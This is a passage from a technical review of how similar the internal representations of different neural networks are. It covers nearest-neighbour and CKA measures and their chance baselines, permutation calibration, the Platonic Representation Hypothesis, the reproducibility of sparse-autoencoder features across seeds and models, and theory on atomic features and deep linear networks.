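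Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only the identity of the inputs closest to each other. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

This is the average share of neighbours the two networks have in common. It does not measure how far away the neighbours are or how everything outside the nearest k is arranged.

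Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi successfully joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on the scene images of Places365, and found early layers more interchangeable than later ones. Researchers later connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination answered questions about images well. A good result shows that the second network can use the first's information after a simple conversion, but not that it would have represented the information that way itself. The result also shows nothing about information the task doesn't need.

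### How unrelated networks score

The mKNN score expected by chance for two unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), regardless of their widths. With n = 1,001 inputs and k = 10, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours, so each of its ten nearest neighbours in the first network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among its ten nearest in the second. The expected score is therefore 0.01.

CKA has a much higher baseline. Suppose both layers have d neurons, and all the activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. XᵀY then has d² entries, each a sum of n products of independent numbers. The square of such a sum is n on average, so the numerator of CKA is about nd².

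The denominator needs ‖XᵀX‖. The d entries on the diagonal of XᵀX are sums of n squares, so each is about n, and together they contribute dn² to ‖XᵀX‖². The remaining entries, about d² of them, are again sums of unrelated products and contribute about nd². The total is nd(n + d). Since the same holds for Y, the denominator is also nd(n + d), and

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

With d = 4,096 neurons, two unrelated networks score about 0.8 on n = 1,024 inputs and 0.04 on n = 100,000. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller than d, which lowers the baseline.

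Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the inflation remains even when the networks are related. Suppose that each column of Y has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in X and is otherwise unrelated to X. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons, a calculation like the one above gives 0.85, barely more than the 0.80 for unrelated networks. Comparing wider and wider networks on the same 1,024 inputs will therefore produce higher CKA even if the networks are not becoming more alike.

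Depth also inflates scores, because researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. For mKNN with the numbers above, one standard deviation is roughly 0.001, so the best match between unrelated networks would score 0.013 instead of 0.010. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks are still more likely to produce a high score by chance. They also tend to be wider, so both effects can make larger models look more similar.

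### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each picture is paired with some other picture's caption, and calculate the score again. Shuffling leaves the activations of each network unchanged, including their width and uneven variance, but destroys any relationship between the two networks. After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

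(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. In the example above, the threshold would be close to 0.80. An observed CKA of 0.85 then becomes 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the value that unlimited inputs would have given.

If the reported score is the highest among many layer pairs, each shuffled score has to be the highest among those pairs as well. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers of a network, search all the pairs again and record the new maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best one would remove only some of the inflation.

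The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the data contain ten photographs of the same building, for example, the shuffle has to respect that grouping. A score above the threshold shows only that the networks are not completely unrelated, which is a weak standard for two models trained on descriptions and pictures of the same world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and capable models recover more and more of the world that produces them.

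Their first experiment compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. They grouped the models by how well they transferred to the tasks in a standard benchmark, then measured similarity within each group using mKNN on Places365 images. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, agreed most with the language models. Fine-tuning the CLIP models to classify ImageNet photographs reduced the agreement.

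Huh and colleagues also found that language models whose representations were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect better language models to do better on both tests anyway.

They also proposed what the models might be converging towards. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which can be observed as an image or as text without losing any information. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, the dot product of its activations for two events a and b equals, up to a constant,

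log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If two events occur together eight times as often as they would if they were independent, their pointwise mutual information is ln 8, or about 2.1. The probabilities depend only on the events, so a network trained on images and one trained on text would end up with the same dot products. To illustrate this, Huh and colleagues derived similar layouts of colours from images and from text, and both roughly matched human perception. They expect real training to move towards such a solution because of the number of tasks, the size of the models and a preference for simple solutions.

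The mathematical argument holds only if observations preserve all the information about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture cannot easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, as expected if missing information limits agreement. They also restrict the hypothesis to models that perform many tasks, and see less convergence so far in fields such as robotics.

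The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.0098, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the score expected from unrelated networks. On average, though, the two models share fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours. This is good evidence of a relationship, but it falls far short of the identical dot products in the idealised argument.

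### What calibration leaves

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They combined 12 language models with 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
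|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | All similarities | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | Wider neighbourhoods | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removes most of the trend in the global measures. For linear CKA, capability accounts for about 74% of the variation in the scores before calibration and 20% afterwards. The RV coefficient is mathematically identical to linear CKA here, but Gröger and colleagues calculated it for only 48 of the pairs and got 0.92 before and 0.31 after. The trend is clearly weaker after calibration in both samples, but the size of what remains is uncertain because the exact figures depend on the choice of models.

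Calibration barely changes the trend for nearest neighbours, because their chance level is only about 0.01 and does not depend on width.

These correlations measure how similarity changes with capability. They give little evidence that the global structure of vision and language models becomes more similar as the language models improve. But all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the global and the local measures, which suggests that the models do have some global structure in common.

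Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together and is sensitive to their exact distances. The uncorrected scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were near zero. They concluded that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

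### Relations or distances

mKNN differs from CKA in two respects at once. It is local, and it uses only the identity of the neighbours. The contrast between the two measures could therefore come from either difference, as You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out in September 2026. To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

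One method compares two networks by their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and it has n − 1 links for n inputs. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. If six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three. A neighbour measure with k = 2 therefore includes no link between the groups, but the tree must include the link from 2 to 8. The expected overlap for unrelated networks is 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

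You and colleagues used the same set-up of 204 model pairs and the same kind of calibration. Every pair shared significantly more tree links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size, as it did for mKNN. Across the pairs, the tree scores and the mKNN scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They concluded that agreement on relations extends from local neighbourhoods to the global scale.

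The two measures are less independent than this suggests. The tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of any tree. The high correlation therefore follows partly from how the measures are defined, and a model pair could score well above chance without agreeing on the few long links that connect distant groups. You and colleagues note that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Their result makes a purely local interpretation less certain, but measuring agreement on the long links separately would provide stronger evidence.

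They then tested distances. Each neighbour or tree link that two networks share receives a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the networks agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. The last two columns show how much of the average score without weights remains:

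| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | mKNN | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall at nearly the same rate, so the main difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. Some decline is inevitable, since a smaller τ reduces the weight of every imperfect match. The percentages are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by about 10%. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on the purpose of the comparison. Agreement this close may not be impressive, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

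The trend with model size also weakened for both measures as the distance requirement became stricter. If larger models were converging on the same distances, the trend should have persisted. Agreement on local and global structure differed mainly under the strictest requirements. At τ = 0.001, all 204 model pairs had significant local agreement, but only 85.3% had significant agreement on the tree. At τ = 0.0001, the shares fell to 89.7% and 40.2%.

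A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. Gröger and colleagues had also found that neighbour agreement extended to video if the video models were large enough. The language models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the trends may not continue in the much more capable models of 2026.

### From shared neighbours to shared features

The results support the claim that more capable vision and language models agree more about which inputs are close to each other. They don't show that the models have the same features. Suppose 1,001 inputs form 91 groups of 11, and two networks both place the members of each group close together, far from all the other groups. Every input then has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so mKNN is 1. But one network could arrange the groups so that a single direction separates animals from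 vehicles, while the other mixes them so that no direction does. The first network would then have a feature that the second lacks.

Conversely, two networks can share a feature and still have few neighbours in common. For example, both might have a direction for whether a caption mentions a date, but this would have little effect on which inputs are neighbours if the direction contributes little to the distances between them. Researchers have to match individual neurons or SAE features to find out whether the networks share such a feature.

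Even a high, calibrated score is open to a philosophical objection. *Zoom In* warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would respond to many of the same pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs with two different things, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents only one of them and is sometimes wrong, or represents either of them. The paper concludes that measures based on covariance cannot show that two models represent the same reality, and suggests analysing what the models use their representations for.

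Scores also depend on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation depends on both the trained model and its input data. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show how symmetrical inputs can make equivalent networks look different.

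In their simplest example, four neurons encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. In one network, the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In a second network, all four are rotated by 45 degrees. A linear readout can recover the input direction perfectly from either network, so neither encoding is better for a task that treats all directions alike.

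Now take inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the first network, each input activates one neuron, and the dot product of any two different inputs is zero. In the second, each input activates two neurons at a strength of 0.71, and adjacent inputs share one of them, so their dot product is 0.5. Linear CKA between the networks is 0.82 instead of 1. Neighbours also differ, because in the first network the other three inputs are equally far from any given input, while in the second the adjacent ones are closer than the opposite one.

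Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry is less obvious. They also showed that continued training can make a network drift between equivalent encodings, which changes its similarity matrix but not its function. Shuffling the inputs cannot correct for this, because it estimates how high unrelated networks score by chance, not how far equivalent networks score below what they should.

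## Matching individual features across networks

When a feature found in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack the feature, or the measuring tool, usually an SAE, may have missed it. These explanations are easy to confuse, but training a second SAE on the first network helps separate them. Suppose half of an SAE's features have a counterpart in an SAE trained on another network. If a second SAE on the first network also finds only half of them, the networks may share every feature, with the misses due entirely to the SAEs. If the second SAE finds nearly all of them, the misses probably reflect a real difference between the networks.

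### Neurons and SAE features in different networks

Two networks have separate activation spaces, so researchers can't measure the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Instead, they run the same inputs through both and look for neurons or features whose activations rise and fall together. Li and colleagues did this for neurons in 2015 and found few matches in the later layers of their image classifiers. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found neurons with matching activations in vision models that differed in architecture and training objective, including image generators. Their search showed that some neurons are widely shared, but it did not show that such neurons are common.

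*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so this low figure doesn't show that the models have different features.

SAEs are meant to remove this obstacle. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare a transformer with Mamba, a type of language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. The circuits that continue a repeated sequence also had similar structures, except that Mamba stored the information about each word one position late. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*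 (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from different language models by the correlation of their activations, and found that the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models' SAE dictionaries. The paper's score describes the relations among features that can be paired, but not the share of features that have a partner.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) count the features shared by two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on each model and compared the features' activations on 89 million texts. About 11,000 features, or 8% of each dictionary, had a one-to-one match with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the minimum to 0.5 raised the count to 27,000, or 21%. The shared features include ones for mechanical bearings, trigonometric half-angle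 identities and species of milkvetch. The search considered only the most promising candidates for each feature, so a complete search might find more matches.

Unrelated features would almost never reach such correlations over so many texts, but it is harder to tell whether matched features are the same. If two on-or-off features are each active on 0.1% of texts, a correlation of 0.7 means that about 70% of the texts that activate one also activate the other. A feature for potatoes might therefore be matched with a feature for fried potatoes.

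Peng and colleagues cite *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) among the studies that document growing similarity between models.

### Circuits in real models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using a fixed list of 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, such as the for loop, instead of matching neurons between the models. For each concept, Wilam wrote some prompts that contain the real construct and others that contain only its keyword, for example in a comment. Some neurons are active on every prompt with a real loop but not on every prompt with the bare word "for". Wilam calls their share of all the loop's neurons the concept fraction.

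Largely the same concepts had a high concept fraction in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. However, the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, about a fifth of the way through. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons rose sharply at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek. Wilam concluded that universality applies to the content of representations but not to the organisation of the computation.

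The agreement on content is weaker than a feature match, because two models can rank the concepts alike even if their neurons respond to different aspects of them. Some of the agreement may also come from the languages, since Wilam explains the concept fraction partly by how ambiguous a keyword is, which is the same for both models. In Qwen, nine keywords from Rust's type and trait system shared far more neurons than random groups of keywords did, but Wilam did not detect this cluster in DeepSeek.

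Part of the difference in location could come from a difference in the typical size of the two models' activations, because Wilam counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in magnitude. Simple classifiers could distinguish real constructs from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the late peak marks the layers with the most dedicated neurons, not the layers where the information first appears. Wilam also switched off the dedicated neurons for individual Python concepts in Qwen. Of the seven concepts with detailed results, four showed a clear selective effect, two a marginal one and one none. Wilam did not run this test on DeepSeek or for Rust, and two models are too few to show how such differences vary across models.

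How similar two circuits appear can also depend on which parts are compared and how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model whose training forced 75% of its weights to zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to a random baseline. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads was high, but it fell sharply once they broke ties at random. For example, if 100 heads tie for ten places in each of two models, a program that always picks the lowest-numbered heads will produce identical lists, while one that picks at random will produce lists that share one head on average.

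Sheng and Fu also point out that several different circuits in one model can preserve the same behaviour. Extracting different circuits or different SAE features from two networks is therefore not enough to show that the networks work differently. They cite earlier work in which the algorithm persisted through training while the individual attention heads that carried it out changed.

### A second SAE on the same network

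Within one network, researchers can compare the dictionary directions of two SAEs directly. They usually count two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7. Random directions almost never meet this threshold. In the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. But matched features can still be 46 degrees apart, and at that angle only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

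In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order but different initial weights. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were close to this average. In one of the paper's tables, 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% had a match in at most 5%. Another table gives 45% and 8% for what appear to be the same settings.

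Match rates differ widely between two other studies from 2026. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, matched 1.1–3.9% of features between seeds. Peng and colleagues matched 91.8% in their smallest SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2, and 54.5% in SAEs 64 times as large.

| Study | Network | Features in the SAE | Data for the SAE | Matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
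| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion tokens | 75% on average |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 8 per dimension of the layer | 1.5 million tokens | 1.1–3.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 90 million texts | 91.8% |
| | | 4,096 | 90 million texts | 87.0% |
| | | 32,768 | 90 million texts | 54.5% |

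### Why the rates differ so much

All four studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the threshold does not explain the spread. Their matching rules differed. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same counterpart, while Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one pairs, as did Peng and colleagues. Borobia and colleagues were stricter and required the two features in each pair to be each other's nearest neighbours. These differences probably matter little, because when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features hardly changed, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

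Insufficient training is a better explanation for the lowest figures. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 56% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with about 18,000 features on the same layer, and fewer than 4% reappeared at all. But they trained each SAE on only 1.5 million tokens, repeated dozens of times, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. The shorter training also left more than a third of the variance in the activations of Gemma 3 and Llama unexplained. Borobia and colleagues attribute their low rate to the many equivalent ways of decomposing activations, but undertrained SAEs would produce the same result.

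Another of their results suggests the same thing. They pruned the models, removing some of the weights, and trained new SAEs on the pruned models. With light pruning, 50–80% of the original features had a match, far more than between two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model. Pruning should not increase the number of matches. Borobia and colleagues took the difference as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning. However, they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so both SAEs may have started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them. This would also help explain why rare features survived pruning best, since a feature that seldom activates receives fewer updates. Training SAEs with different seeds on the original and pruned models would test this explanation.

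More training does not entirely remove the dependence on the seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

As dictionaries grow, the number of matched features can rise while the percentage falls. On Gemini, Peng and colleagues matched 470 of 512 features (92%) in the small SAEs and 17,856 of 32,768 (54%) in the large ones. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, and the largest of these SAEs also used twice as many features per input. In other networks, the percentage doesn't always fall. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the features that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% of the dictionary as its size rose from 16,384 to 65,536. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, they rose from 6% to 47%.

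Seed dependence also varies with the type of SAE. The studies in the table that found strong seed dependence mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. On GPT-2 with k = 64, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10% of TopK features almost never reappeared. The share was 0.3% for an older type of SAE that had a similar number of active features but was trained with a penalty on the sum of their strengths. But the older SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE, so a higher match rate does not necessarily mean a better SAE.

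Even a high match rate can partly reflect the size of the SAE's dictionary. Of the 512 features in Peng and colleagues' smallest Gemini SAE, 470 had a match in an SAE of the same size trained with another seed, but only 303 had a match in every larger SAE. One reason is that features can split. At 512 features, one feature responded to nearly all words starting with "a". At 2,048, its counterpart responded to only 24% of words starting with "ab", because a separate feature responded to those words instead. At 131,072, a single feature again covered 95% of them. The gap at intermediate sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active features per input.

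### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2, those that rarely reappear, activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from passages that activated it. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable features therefore tend to respond to spelling patterns, such as "Div" at the start of a word. They also contribute less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing stable features damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

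Individual unstable features do not reappear in other SAEs, but the unstable features of different SAEs occupy a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the unstable and stable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions their directions substantially use. It was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one SAE also fitted those of the others well. Some overlap is expected for a subspace this large, because a fixed 59% of the dimensions would capture an average of 59% of the squared length of random directions.

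Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this could happen. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 of them their own directions and putting the other 20 in a common plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane, and the seed determines which ones an SAE learns. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, though the researchers do not claim that it accounts for all of them.

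### The uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues asked when a network's activations have only one sparse description. They assume that for every input x, the activations f(x) are exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)**a**₁ + z₂(x)**a**₂ + … + z_M(x)**a**_M

where the strengths z are never negative and at most K of them are above zero. Two further conditions matter. No combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out, which ensures that the strengths can be worked out from f(x). The inputs must also be rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths.

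Under these conditions, a second dictionary might also reproduce every f(x) exactly and meet the same condition against cancellation. If it has the same M and K, it must be identical to the original except for the order of its features. It cannot use fewer than K features per input, and if it has fewer than M features in total, it must use at least 2K for some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features of the original, unique dictionary atomic.

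The argument for equal M and K is easiest to follow with K = 2. Inputs that combine features 1 and 2 fill part of the plane spanned by **a**₁ and **a**₂. The second dictionary also uses two features at a time, so it can reach only a finite number of planes. Any other plane meets this one in at most a line, and finitely many lines cannot cover the part that the inputs fill, so one of the second dictionary's planes must be the same plane. The same holds for the plane spanned by **a**₁ and **a**₃. These two planes meet only in the line along **a**₁, so the second dictionary must have a feature along that line. Repeating the argument for every feature gives the whole dictionary.

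The theorem assumes that a network can be described in terms of atomic features, so it does not establish that any real network has them. Its conditions are also demanding. Twenty features in a plane violate the condition on cancellation, because any three of them can be combined to give zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the artificial example of Gerasimov and colleagues, and the parts of that example that SAEs fail to reproduce are the ones that break the condition. The richness condition fails when one feature implies another. For example, a text about hash browns is also about potatoes. One can then move part of the potato direction into the hash brown direction without changing which features are active, so the directions are no longer unique.

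Real SAEs also reproduce activations only approximately and have too few features. A second theorem, the recovery principle, deals with this. It applies to an SAE with m features that uses K per input and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. If no two features always occur together and their strengths are spread widely enough, the SAE approximately recovers every atomic feature i for which

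pᵢ ≥ C (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + … + p₍M₎)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, the sum covers all features less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore recover more of the common features, but two SAEs may still recover different rare ones. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an SAE 64 times as large is guaranteed to recover only eight times as many. A third theorem extends the result to features that imply one another, but it covers only when the features are active, not their directions.

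The measurements support the main predictions. For both embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, the SAEs shared 26–59% of their features. For comparison, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched between collections, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' agreement.

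The theory covers one network at a time. For two networks, Peng and colleagues only propose that the same strengths z could appear with different directions, and the 8% of features matched between Gemini and Nemotron modestly support this. They also tested only the final vectors of embedding models. They used AI to complete the general proofs and checked the theoretical results in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, so the main uncertainty is whether real networks meet the theory's assumptions.

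### SAEs on untrained networks

A match rate needs a baseline here too, because an SAE might find reproducible features in anything that processes text. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as before. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, many features were stable in the trained GPT-2 and almost none in the random one. Reproducible features therefore depend on what the network has learned, not only on the SAE or the text.

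The automatic descriptions did not reliably distinguish the two networks. A language model could also use the descriptions of many features in the random GPT-2 to predict which passages would activate them. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is reproducible, let alone universal.

This control tests SAEs within one network. A comparison between networks needs a separate control, because two untrained language models might also have matching activations. Both models receive the same words, and a feature that responds to a single word could appear in each without training.

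### How to read a claimed match rate

- What changed between the two sets of features? It may have been the network's seed, its architecture or data, or only the seed of the SAE.
- If the claim is about two networks, how many features does a second SAE find again in each network alone?
- Did the researchers compare directions or activations? If they compared activations, which inputs did they use?
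- What was the threshold, and how much does the rate change with a slightly different one?
- Could several features match the same counterpart, and does the total include features that never activate?
- Is the figure an average over features, or the share that reappear nearly every time? How many seeds does it rest on?
- How large were the SAEs, how many features did they use per input, and how much of the variance did they explain? It helps to know the number of matches as well as the percentage.
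- Did the SAEs start from different weights and train for long enough?
- What rate do untrained networks reach under the same procedure?
- Do the matched features have similar effects and connections in both networks, or do they only respond to the same inputs?

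## Shared data and training as the explanation

The simplest explanation for shared features is that the networks were trained in similar ways on data with the same regularities. This explanation does not require an analogy with physics, and it predicts where the networks' features should differ as well as where they should match.

### A network with one hidden unit

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Consider one with two inputs, a single hidden unit and no ReLU. The hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output layer has to rebuild both inputs from that one number. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and the covariance matrix

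C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each input has variance 2, and because their covariance is 1, they tend to be high or low together. If the hidden unit's weights point at an angle θ and the output layer uses the same direction, the average squared error is

error = 2 − sin 2θ

The error is lowest at 45 degrees, where it is 1. This is the direction (1, 1), the eigenvector of C with the larger eigenvalue, 3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The weights end up on the line along this direction from almost any starting point. Networks trained from different seeds therefore learn the same feature, the sum of the two inputs, apart from its sign and scale.

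If the covariance is −1 instead of 1, the error becomes 2 + sin 2θ, and the network learns (1, −1), the difference between the inputs, from every seed. If C is the identity matrix, the error is 1 at every angle. The final direction then depends on the starting weights, so different seeds give different directions, although nothing about the networks has changed.

Networks trained from different seeds can agree on a feature only because they share a dataset. A finite sample of uncorrelated inputs will have a slight correlation by chance. Networks that train on that sample for long enough will agree on a direction, but networks trained on a fresh sample will probably learn a different one.

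### Deep linear networks

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived similar results for networks that learn the properties of a set of items. These networks have a hidden layer but no ReLU, so they can compute only weighted sums. Even so, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes long plateaus in their training, followed by sudden improvements.

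A variant of one of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. A singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. If a mode starts with a small strength ε, the time the network needs to learn it is about

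t = (1/s) ln(s/ε)

in units set by the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, this gives:

| Distinction | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | s | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared by all) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animal or plant | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Bird or fish | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Tree or flower | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 6.9 |

The data alone determine the modes. The seed affects each mode's starting strength, but the time needed to learn the mode depends only logarithmically on that strength. For starting weights of the same size, a network with a wider hidden layer typically starts with stronger modes and learns them slightly sooner. Two networks stopped early in training are therefore more likely to share broad distinctions than fine ones.

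Width also limits how many modes the network can learn. With three hidden units, it learns the first two modes and one mixture of the last two. The last two are equally strong, so the seed determines which mixture, just as it determined the direction when the covariance matrix was the identity.

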